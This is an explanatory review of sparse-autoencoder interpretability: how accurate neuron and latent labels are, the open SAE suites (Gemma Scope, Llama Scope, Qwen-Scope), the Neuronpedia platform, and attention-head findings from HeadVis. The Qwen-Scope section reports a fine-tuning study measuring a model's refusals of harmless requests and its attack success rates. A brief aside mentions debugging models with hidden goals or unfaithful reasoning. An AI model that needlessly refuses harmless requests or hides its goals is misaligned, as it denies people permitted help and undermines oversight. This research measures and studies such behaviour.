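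The corpus also determines which latents appear inactive. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B and examined an SAE with about 131,000 latents. In excerpts of 256 tokens, 15% of the latents never activated. With text from the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, the figure fell to 1%.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that were classified as dead in Neuronpedia's data. They wrote prompts using the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses. This activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, and 9.1% of those in the MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons. In most successful cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. The experiment shows that these latents can be active, but a lone token is such unusual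 input that the result is weak evidence of what they do in ordinary text.

### Inaccurate labels with high scores

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested a random sample of 300 of OpenAI's best neuron descriptions, drawn from about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit it, and checked whether the neuron became active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and checked whether that text fit the description.

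On average, only 64% of the words that fit a neuron's description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the text that activated it fit the description. A neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". It also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for four-digit years responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

These failures are compatible with high simulation scores because OpenAI calculated each score from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers, but an excerpt can expose the error only if it contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance that any of the five random excerpts will is

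1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The description would therefore escape detection about 99.5% of the time. Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test, so a catalogue's users can't rely on it to choose among the highest-scoring labels. The score may still be useful across its whole range, since this comparison covers only scores between 0.8 and 1.

The test was strict in counting any activation above zero as a response, so a neuron that was barely active on an unrelated word would lose points even if it responded much more strongly to the right words. The results also concern neurons, and SAE latents may do better. But detection has the same weakness, because it normally draws its non-activating excerpts at random and so seldom includes a near miss such as "2001". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of these excerpts needs work.

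Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the labelled neurons in the way their labels suggest. For example, the model should complete the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have when the prompt mentions 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, times and locations. In every category except numbers, changing the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions picked out had about as much effect as changing random neurons.

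These layers did contain the relevant information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons carried it. When the researchers instead chose neurons whose activations matched the concept in the test sentences, the effect was much larger. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the total effect. No single neuron had a causal effect on any task they tried, which weakens the case for a catalogue that gives each neuron its own page.

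One remedy is to look for counterexamples before publishing a description. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 propose counterexamples and then revise the description based on how the neuron responded. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, extend this idea with an agent that proposes several competing descriptions and writes prompts to tell them apart. On Gemma 2 models, the agent's descriptions were better than those written in a single attempt. The agent also leaves a record of its tests, so readers can see which alternatives it ruled out. If the same metrics guide the agent and grade its final answer, though, someone else should still test the result.

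Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from top examples were concise and good at excluding unrelated text, but became less accurate for weaker activations. Descriptions written from the whole range covered more of the latent's behaviour but were sometimes too broad. Tests on top examples alone can't reveal this trade-off. *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, which compares ways of labelling 40 latents of Gemma 3 27B, still relies on top examples, using each latent's five strongest to write a label and the next ten to test it.

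Studies that use human judges usually have the same problem, because they show paid online raters only the strongest examples. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues instead measure how well a description correlates with a neuron's activations across all inputs. They cut the cost of this by a factor of about 40, partly with a statistical method for combining noisy ratings. They studied image networks, so the saving may differ for text.

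### Effects on the output

A description based on activating text covers when a latent becomes active but not how it affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active mainly in text about business competition and makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Neither fact fully describes the latent, but together they suggest that it helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

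The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. This standard is lenient because one strong activation can outweigh four failures. For the output test, they forced the latent to a high activation while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two other latents chosen at random. A judge model then tried to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

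Descriptions written from activating examples usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test than descriptions written from promoted tokens, with often large gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best overall results, with gains of 6 to 10 points on Gemma 2. Even so, success on the output test reached only about 66% for latents in the residual stream and 45–50% for those in the MLP layers. Some of these failures may not mean the description is false, because the test is noisy and MLP latents may be harder to steer. Still, an MLP latent chosen by its label to change a model's behaviour will often not have the expected effect.

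The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41 cases. In 23, the promoted tokens gave a more general version of the same concept. In another 23, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and in 13 they had no clear relation. A page with only one description would have been accurate but incomplete for many of these latents.

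Paulo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input, and its detection score was 0.6. Among the latents they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. A low score may therefore mean that the description should cover the latent's effect on the output instead of its input, and a catalogue that discarded every low-scoring latent would lose some that are easy to understand.

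Adding promoted tokens to the prompt takes little compute, because one matrix multiplication produces the list. This remedy works only for effects that the model's vocabulary can express. A latent that tracks a token's position in a sentence, for example, may not promote any particular word.

### Vague wording

Some descriptions are hard to test because they are vague. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions. One OpenAI description, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could include pasta, mozzarella or neither. Another, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", doesn't make clear whether the neuron should respond to 1995. GPT-4o mini's description of latent 25956, "information related to funding and support efforts", is also vague and could apply to a budget, a charity appeal or a letter of thanks.

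Huang and colleagues suggested writing descriptions in something closer to a programming language than ordinary English. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed a structured language of this kind. Its descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. In user studies, they also helped people form accurate ideas of what latents respond to. Huang and colleagues had warned that readers might need training to understand such a language. That training may be worthwhile for a catalogue of millions of entries, where an ambiguous label makes it hard to search for a latent, compare two latents or decide whether a test has proved the label wrong.

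## Open suites of sparse autoencoders

A browser of latents needs a trained SAE for each part of the model it covers, and most research groups cannot afford to train SAEs for every layer of a large model. A few laboratories have therefore trained whole suites and released the weights. For the first Gemma Scope suite, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

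Storage was a large part of the expense. Each activation vector in the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 four-byte numbers. The researchers trained SAEs of most widths on 8 billion tokens, so the vectors for one location fill about 115 terabytes. There are three locations in each of the model's 42 layers, and the whole suite required about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes). The researchers kept the activations on disk because storing them for weeks was typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model again. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind reported about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than one trillion trained parameters.

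Shared weights also let different studies refer to the same latent. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) hoped that their suite would serve as a "common language" for researchers. A reference to a latent is clear only if it names the exact SAE. Gemma Scope's main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity, and latent 5,000 is a different direction in each. Llama Scope uses names such as L1R-8x-TopK, which identifies layer 1, the residual stream, a dictionary with eight latents per dimension, and the type of SAE.

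Before these releases, the largest SAEs were for closed models, whose activations outsiders couldn't see. Anthropic had trained one with 34 million latents on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had trained one with 16 million on a single layer of GPT-4.

### What the suites cover

Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 cover three sites in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer, and the residual stream. Llama Scope covers four sites in each of 32 layers, with two dictionary widths for each site, which makes 256 dictionaries with about 21 million latents in total.

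*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers only the residual stream but a wider range of models. Two of its seven models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It has 544 SAEs in 14 groups, and each group has one SAE for every layer.

Six of the seven are base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer suite for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 14 GPUs, so a fairly small team can now train SAEs for small models. In June 2026 they promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

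| Suite | Models | Base or chat | Parts covered | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Mostly base | Three sites in every layer | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | Three sites in every layer, plus transcoders | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Both | Three sites in every layer, plus transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries | 16,000 to 1 million |
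| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Six base, one chat | Residual stream in every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B; nine layers of 8B | Chat | Three sites in every layer; residual stream only for 8B | 16,000 and 65,000 for 1.7B |

Both Gemma Scope suites have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse the weights with credit. Qwen-Scope's terms are more restrictive: they prohibit using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", and anyone who breaks them loses authorization automatically. This wording leaves some doubt about whether a company may use Qwen-Scope to steer a commercial model.

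### Deciding when a latent is active

Suppose an encoder computes the values 2, 0.3 and 0.1 for three latents, and only the first reflects something in the text. A ReLU keeps all three. Subtracting 0.5 from each value beforehand would remove the two weak ones, but it would also reduce the 2 to 1.5. JumpReLU avoids this by giving each latent its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

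With θ = 0.5, the output is 2, 0 and 0. The threshold determines whether a latent is active but does not change the value of an active one.

Thresholds are hard to train because the loss includes ‖f(x)‖₀, the number of active latents, which stays the same under almost any tiny change in the threshold θ and then jumps by one. Its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and doesn't show which way to move the threshold. The researchers used an approximate gradient that treats the jump as a steep slope over a narrow range.

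For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the simple count with a penalty proportional to (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)², where L* is the target number of active latents on a typical token. They chose targets between 10 and 150. A second penalty discourages latents from being active too often, and an aggressive version eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. This helps a catalogue because latents that are active on almost every token are hard to describe.

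Qwen-Scope instead uses TopK, which keeps the 50 or 100 largest values and sets the rest to zero. A latent can be inactive because others are stronger, so the examples on its page depend partly on the other latents. He, Shu and colleagues also trained Llama Scope with TopK, but converted the finished SAEs to a fixed threshold to avoid this problem.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes the state of a model at one point. A transcoder describes a step in the model's computation. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output through a sparse set of latents, by minimizing

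‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Transcoders make it easier to record connections between entries in a catalogue. The proposal about InceptionV1's car detector included the claim that wheel and window detectors feed into it. Making a similar claim about two latents in a language model requires calculating how much the earlier one contributes to the later one. This calculation is simple for transcoder latents because the direct connection between them is linear when the attention patterns are held fixed.

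Gemma Scope 2 also includes skip transcoders, which add a term W_skip x to the prediction. This term captures the linear part of the MLP layer's behaviour, and the latents describe the rest. Adding it made the predictions more accurate for a given number of active latents. The disadvantage for a catalogue is that the linear part has no entries.

When one feature persists across several layers, separate SAEs may produce an entry for it in each layer. Crosscoders address this duplication by learning one dictionary for several layers together. McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, but found that many of the latents represented "more or less the same concept". The crosscoder they released covers four layers of each model. Each latent's encoder uses activations from one layer, and its decoder can reconstruct that layer and later ones.

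A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to computation, with latents that help predict the MLP outputs of several layers. Gemma Scope 2 includes them only for the 270M and 1B models because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. The researchers compared cross-layer and ordinary transcoders by tracing which latents influenced the model's next token. On their published example prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents to account for the same share of the total influence. Having fewer latents makes an explanation easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate.

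### How the suites perform

The main test of an SAE is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the model runs. Researchers then measure how much the model's prediction loss increases. Another common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would have an FVU of 1, and a perfect one would have an FVU of 0.

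Not all the suites define this measure the same way. Llama Scope's "explained variance" divides the error by ‖x‖² instead of by the distance from the average. Suppose two activations are 10 and 12, and an SAE returns 11 for both. Its FVU is 1, because it returns the average and captures none of the difference between them, but Llama Scope's formula gives it about 99% explained variance. Percentages from different suites are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

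Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs increased the loss more than MLP or attention SAEs did, even though their FVU was similar. They suggested that this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas a single MLP or attention layer contributes only a small part of it. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, He, Wang and colleagues found that attention SAEs did worst. The two teams took attention activations before and after a final linear step, respectively, which may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, a good FVU is weak evidence that an SAE has kept the information the model uses.

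The error also depends on the text. Gemma Scope's SAEs performed best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because they were trained mostly on English text. A catalogue built from them may therefore describe the model's handling of other languages less completely.

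SAEs trained on a base model transfer fairly well to its chat version. On responses by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they increased the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself. The FVU results were less favourable. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that chat training adds some new features with little effect on the loss. If so, a base-model catalogue would lack entries for those features. Gemma Scope 2 therefore includes separate chat SAEs. The researchers started from the base SAEs and continued training on chat responses, so users can compare the two versions of a dictionary directly.

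The choice of SAE type seems to matter little for interpretability. Human raters found latents from JumpReLU, TopK and a third type about equally interpretable, and scores based on simulated activations were also similar across the three. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used a test similar to detection. In the 1B base model, latents that were active less often scored slightly better. Wider SAEs and those with more active latents reconstructed activations better but scored about the same.

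Wider SAEs are not always better. A latent in a narrow SAE often splits into multiple, more specialized latents in a wider one, so a bigger catalogue may contain finer divisions of the same concepts instead of new ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, attention SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. He, Wang and colleagues suggest splitting as a possible cause but did not test this. To help others study such questions, Gemma Scope 2 includes some SAEs that differ only in their random seed and others trained with the Matryoshka method, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

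McDougall and colleagues also list problems they hope others will use the suite to solve. Nobody can yet easily measure how much an SAE misses, or say whether some features are truly non-linear and so impossible for an SAE to capture. The researchers want SAEs compared with simple baselines on practical tasks, which is sensible given that DeepMind had published negative results on SAEs earlier in 2025. They are now more interested in using existing SAEs to debug strange behaviour, such as unfaithful reasoning or hidden goals, than in new types of SAE.

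### Qwen-Scope as a development tool

Deng and colleagues judged their suite mainly by whether it could help people develop models. They demonstrated four kinds of use.

When a Qwen3 model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into an English answer, the researchers found that latent 6159, which they associate with Chinese, was highly active. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. Strengthening another latent made the model continue a modern story in classical Chinese. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such steering works.

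**Evaluating benchmarks.** The researchers treated the latents that a benchmark activates as a record of the abilities it tests. A benchmark is redundant if a small sample of its questions activates most of the same latents as the full set. Across 17 benchmarks, redundancy had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with how well small samples reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Larger benchmarks may tend to score higher on both measures, which could explain some of the correlation but not all of it, because SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions and fairly low redundancy.

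They also found that MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the latents that the easier GSM8K problems activate, and concluded that a test suite with MATH can safely omit GSM8K. That conclusion seems too strong, since MATH doesn't activate the other 37% and some of those latents may matter.

To detect toxic text, the researchers selected up to ten latents that were active more often in toxic examples than in clean ones, and flagged any text that activated at least one. In the best layer, this rule had an F1 score above 0.90 (1 is perfect) for English. Latents chosen with English examples also worked well in several European languages but much less well in Amharic, Arabic and Chinese.

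The researchers then looked for safety-related latents that existing training examples did not activate, and generated new examples to activate them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different mixtures of safety data:

| Safety examples | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
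| 4,000 real, 4,000 chosen by latent | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Training on the examples chosen by latent gave nearly the same accuracy as training on a dataset 15 times as large. However, the whole improvement came from fewer unnecessary refusals. The model did not become harder to misuse, and attacks succeeded slightly more often than with 8,000 real examples.

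To stop models from switching language unexpectedly, the researchers fine-tuned them with a penalty that applied when latents for the unwanted language were more active than usual. In Qwen3-1.7B, with the larger of two training sets, the share of responses that switched to Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%. In Qwen3-8B it fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%. The reduction exceeded 50% in ten of the 12 combinations of Qwen model, language and training set.

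The researchers took a different approach to endless repetition, a rare failure in which a model gets stuck in a loop. Reinforcement learning seldom corrects this failure because it seldom occurs during training. They therefore strengthened repetition latents to produce one repetitive answer in each group of sampled answers for training to penalize. Repetition fell much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models, while results on general benchmarks were mixed.

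The researchers had identified these latents from cases of endless repetition, and strengthening or suppressing them changed how often the model repeated itself. But the latents were also highly active when the model repeated a question at the user's request or copied out the options in a multiple-choice test, so the researchers decided against suppressing them directly. A catalogue entry labelled "endless repetition" would have been too narrow, even with causal evidence behind it.

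## Neuronpedia as shared infrastructure

A released SAE is a file of weights. To make its features browsable, someone must run text through the model, store the examples that activate each feature, generate descriptions and host a website. Neuronpedia does this for many research groups.

### From a game to a research platform

In the summer of 2023, Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, combined data and code from OpenAI with data from Neuroscope to build a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. An early experiment turned the site into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players wrote explanations of neurons, and language models scored them. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. This suggests that volunteers can compete with a language model at the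 task, but the comparison depends on automatic scores, which can be high even for inaccurate explanations.

Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question. He rebuilt the site for researchers with direction from Joseph Bloom, who had trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, and a year's funding from the Long Term Future Fund. *Announcing Neuronpedia* compared the plan to the shared databases that biologists use for genomes and proteins. In early 2025 Lin paused work on most new functions for two months to prepare the code for release, and in March he published it with more than four terabytes of data.

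### From a search to a citation

A researcher who wants to know whether GPT-2 Small has a latent for Star Wars can search Neuronpedia for the phrase, which finds latents whose descriptions have a similar meaning but misses any with a poor description. They can also enter a sentence about Star Wars, which the site runs through the model to find the latents that respond most. This doesn't rely on descriptions, but it may also return latents that respond to almost any sentence. The 2024 version could search about 300,000 latents by sentence and filter the results by layer or token.

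The announcement's demonstration used latent 21474 in layer 9, which seemed to be related to Star Wars. The site's developers entered a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine in the box for testing new text on the latent's page, and the latent responded to those names. They considered such tests crucial because a latent's strongest examples can mislead. This test could only support the Star Wars description, though. To find out whether the latent responds to science fiction in general, a researcher would also need to try a sentence about Star Trek.

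The next step is to steer the model with the latent's direction. The user sets the steering strength, the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the random seed. If the model mentions Jedi in a story about gardening only when steered, the latent probably affects what it writes about. Testing several prompts and seeds would make the evidence stronger.

Researchers can save a latent to a list with a description, and other users can comment on it. Bloom used such lists in a research post on the forum LessWrong. Each latent and list has its own URL, so papers can link to it and web articles can embed the live page.

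Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) states that the site stores the results of text searches and steering, so a shared link opens the same result later. It does not store one-off tests of a sentence on a latent's page. A researcher who wants to report those tests needs to keep their own record, including the sentences that counted against the latent's description.

### Downloads and private copies

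Programs can retrieve the same data through Neuronpedia's API. Adding a short phrase to a latent's web address returns its page as structured data. Lin asked people not to fetch pages this way 100,000 times in a loop and offered bulk downloads instead. A Python library also lets users upload their own direction and steer a model with it.

Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* page offers complete downloads for some SAEs and lets users request others by email. The page may be out of date, because Lin wrote in March 2025 that the downloadable datasets included all of the site's public data. Complete datasets are important for research on the catalogues themselves. For example, estimating the share of accurate descriptions requires a random sample, which browsing won't provide.

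Anyone can also run a private copy of Neuronpedia with their own models and data. The copy starts with an empty database, so the user must import whatever they want to browse. Testing sentences and steering require a separate program that runs the model, and the standard local setup supports only one at a time. According to the project documentation on Ecosyste.ms, generating pages for a new SAE takes 30 minutes to a few hours. The code has an MIT licence, so others can modify and reuse it, but anyone who wants to add data to the public collection must contact the Neuronpedia team.

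### Size in 2025 and 2026

The available figures for the two dates count different things:

| | March 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 | More than 40 on the home page |
| Latents and similar entries | Over 60 million | Over 50 million available to search |
| Explanations | Over 50 million | No total given |
| Ordinary neurons | No total given | 8.6 million in 10 models |
| Attention heads | No total given | Over 36,000 in 37 models |
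| Data | Over 4 terabytes | Over 5 terabytes |

The search may not cover every entry, so the lower figure for latents in 2026 doesn't mean that the collection shrank. The number of models grew much faster than the amount of data, perhaps because many recent additions cover only one layer of a model. All 14 SAEs that Lin and Chanin listed in June 2026 were single-layer additions, whereas Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models.

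The neuron figures also differ slightly, with 10 models in Neuronpedia's documentation and nine in a headline on its home page. The same headline mentions 1.3 million community explanations, which would cover only about 15% of the 8.6 million neurons even if each explained a different one.

### Who checks an entry

According to Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs*, contributors fill in a form that takes less than five minutes, and the team promises a reply within 72 hours. The team then does part of the upload by hand. The page gives no criteria for accepting an SAE and mentions no scientific review. In 2024 the developers hoped to add benchmarks as quality control, and the site now has a section for SAE evaluations. A good benchmark result for an SAE would not show that the description of any particular latent is correct.

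Users share the work of correcting descriptions. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that they can vote on an explanation, add their own or comment on a latent. They can also ask a language model to write a new explanation. Latent 2146 in a Gemma 2 9B SAE, for example, has two:

- "mentions of 'source' in various contexts, particularly related to files and data", by GPT-4o mini
- "the word 'source' and contexts related to sourcing information", by Claude 3.5 Haiku

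The first description refers to computer files, and the second could include a journalist's sources. The page shows both, along with the method that produced them and the account that requested each one. Showing both is better than silently replacing the old description because readers can see the disagreement. But the documentation describes no editor or procedure for settling it. Votes could help, though a popular explanation might just be the one that best fits the top examples. The terms of use don't guarantee that anything on the site is correct.

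### Identifiers and versions

Neuronpedia names its entries systematically. Its *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the example GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB, which identifies the model, the layer, the residual stream and the SAE's author, Joseph Bloom. Adding a colon and a number identifies one latent. SAEs that use the same method at the same site in different layers form a set, and one or more sets form a release, which usually accompanies a paper.

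Many pages also record where their data came from. One page for Gemma 2 27B lists the exact Gemma Scope SAE, the text collection and the sample of 24,576 excerpts. Another researcher could use this information to repeat most of the work.

The documentation describes no version numbers for individual entries, no DOIs (the permanent identifiers that journals use) and no way to retrieve an earlier version of a page. A link therefore identifies a latent, but the votes and descriptions on its page can change after a paper cites it, and contributors can ask the site to delete their data. Authors who rely on an entry should save a dated copy.

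This weakness results partly from the site's strategy. According to the 2024 announcement, some functions would probably become obsolete quickly, which would be a sign of success because researchers would have answered the questions behind them. This strategy is sensible for experimental software, but a reference collection must keep old entries available. After releasing the code, Lin promised to be more cautious about changes to the database and to document them better.

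### From stored pages to answers on request

In 2023, Neuronpedia mainly displayed data that others had computed. By 2024 it could run new text through a model, and in 2025 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced that users could generate attribution graphs for their own prompts. An attribution graph shows which latents contributed to an output and how they influenced one another. For example, when a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might link "Dallas" to latents for Texas, and those latents to the answer "Austin".

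Users can annotate a graph, share it and change the latents' values to see whether the output changes as the graph implies. This test matters because Anthropic says the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps. The Gemma graphs use transcoders from Gemma Scope, so the tool builds its explanations from latents in the catalogue. An inaccurate description of a latent may therefore mislead a reader even when all the graph's connections are correct.

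The first graphs had latents for the MLP layers but none for attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include both. These graphs use a method from OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, and also show which latents cause attention to move from one word to another.

Other additions in 2026 compute results on request, including Natural Language Autoencoders, which translate activations into English, and the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model may be representing at each token. In August the team introduced interp-engine, its own software for running the models. Computing results on request lets users investigate questions that nobody anticipated when building the catalogue. But the results depend on software that may change, whereas a downloaded page stays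 the same.

Neuronpedia's live tools require someone to keep the models running. In June 2026 Neuronpedia ran more than 20 models live, fewer than it had pages for. A 2025 copy of Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* had pages to browse, but users had to contact the team to search by running text. Without live computation, a reader has to rely mostly on the stored examples.

### Use in research and complaints about quality

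Published research uses Neuronpedia's data as well as its pages. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which some researchers had suspected were by-products of training. They took the activation densities of Gemma Scope latents from Neuronpedia, but had to calculate densities over 100 million tokens for the SAEs they trained themselves.

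This is a good use of the catalogue, because a density is a measurement and doesn't depend on anyone's description. Its reliability varies with how common the latent is. The sample for the Gemma 2 27B page contained about 3.1 million tokens. In a sample of that size, a latent with a density of 10% would be active more than 300,000 times, which is plenty. A latent active on one token in a million would be active only about three times on average. If those occurrences were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about 4%:

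(1 − 0.000001)^3,145,728 ≈ e^−3.15 ≈ 0.04

A latent with a density of zero on its page may still activate, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed in an experiment with supposedly dead latents.

Other people have built tools on the site. One compares two latents side by side, and another looks for recurring patterns of connections in attribution graphs. These tools are evidence that the shared format saves work, but they don't show that the entries are accurate.

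Some of the clearest complaints about quality come from Neuronpedia's own developers. In 2024 they admitted that the automatic explanations were "not currently amazing". Two years later, the existing methods produced "generic, unhelpful explanations", such as "snippets of code", for a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code, so the team wrote a new method that gave more specific ones, such as "for loop and its iterable". They also had to simplify the sample code, because it contained words the model had never learned, which led to nonsensical examples. Each neuron needed separate lists of examples for positive and negative activations, since both had meanings. One neuron was strongly positive for the keyword "for" and strongly negative for the function "sorted", and the usual page would have shown only one of these.

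Lin and colleagues warned that this work had "not yet been fully validated" and told researchers to be cautious before using it. Many other entries have had no more validation than this one, but their pages don't include a warning like this.

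## Discoveries that began with a catalogue

A page with a vague or untested description can still start a useful investigation, because a researcher who notices something odd in the examples can test it. OpenAI credited its discovery of the high-low frequency detector to Microscope's speed. This neuron, in an image classifier, responds when one side of its view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. Few people would have thought to design an experiment to look for one. OpenAI's circuits project, which analysed individual neurons and the connections between them, did the follow-up work.

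The claim about speed is plausible, since a researcher who waits minutes for each neuron will look at far fewer. But it comes from the team that built Microscope, and the announcement includes no comparison with a search done without it. The record for HeadVis, Anthropic's viewer for attention heads, is much more detailed.

### Attention heads in HeadVis

To decide which earlier tokens to take information from, an attention head gives each pair of tokens a score. Up to a constant factor, the score is

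(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the activation vector at the current token, xⱼ is the vector at an earlier token, and W_Q and W_K are two of the head's weight matrices. The head converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one. A token attends strongly to another when the attention weight between them is high.

HeadVis shows which tokens attend to which in ordinary text. It can also explain a score by writing each activation vector as a sum of latents, with activations f and directions d. The score then becomes a sum of terms of the form

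fₐ f_b (W_Q dₐ) · (W_K d_b)

Each term pairs a latent at the current token with a latent at the earlier one, and the largest terms suggest why the head attended to the earlier token. Luger and colleagues applied the tool to heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, using the 10 million latents of a crosscoder.

The first heads examined were induction heads, which help a model repeat patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model has just read "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B". One such head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The text contained no earlier "gleam", so literal repetition couldn't explain this. The largest term paired a latent for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head was matching rhymes, although it copied only a line break.

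Earlier research had explained another head, in an early layer, as helping the model measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Browsing ordinary text revealed two more behaviours. The model splits the year 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends from later to earlier parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

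The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to check whether the head's internal activations also differed between the three behaviours. The activations for each behaviour formed a separate cluster, so the researchers were fairly confident that the head has several unrelated functions. They proposed but have not carried out a more direct test, which is to build three heads with one behaviour each and check that together they reproduce the original.

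The examples and the latents both suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. A catalogue is bad at revealing this kind of limit because it displays inputs that activate a unit, so the missing years leave no examples. But nobody would have run the experiment without browsing first, since a test of line width gives no reason to try different years.

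### The foreign city

For a third head, in a middle layer, the tokens with the most attention were mostly places, with some people and sports teams. In one text, the head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. This suggested that the head attends from one thing to another that doesn't belong with it. In sentences the researchers wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

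They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention didn't depend on nationality, this would happen about 20% of the time.

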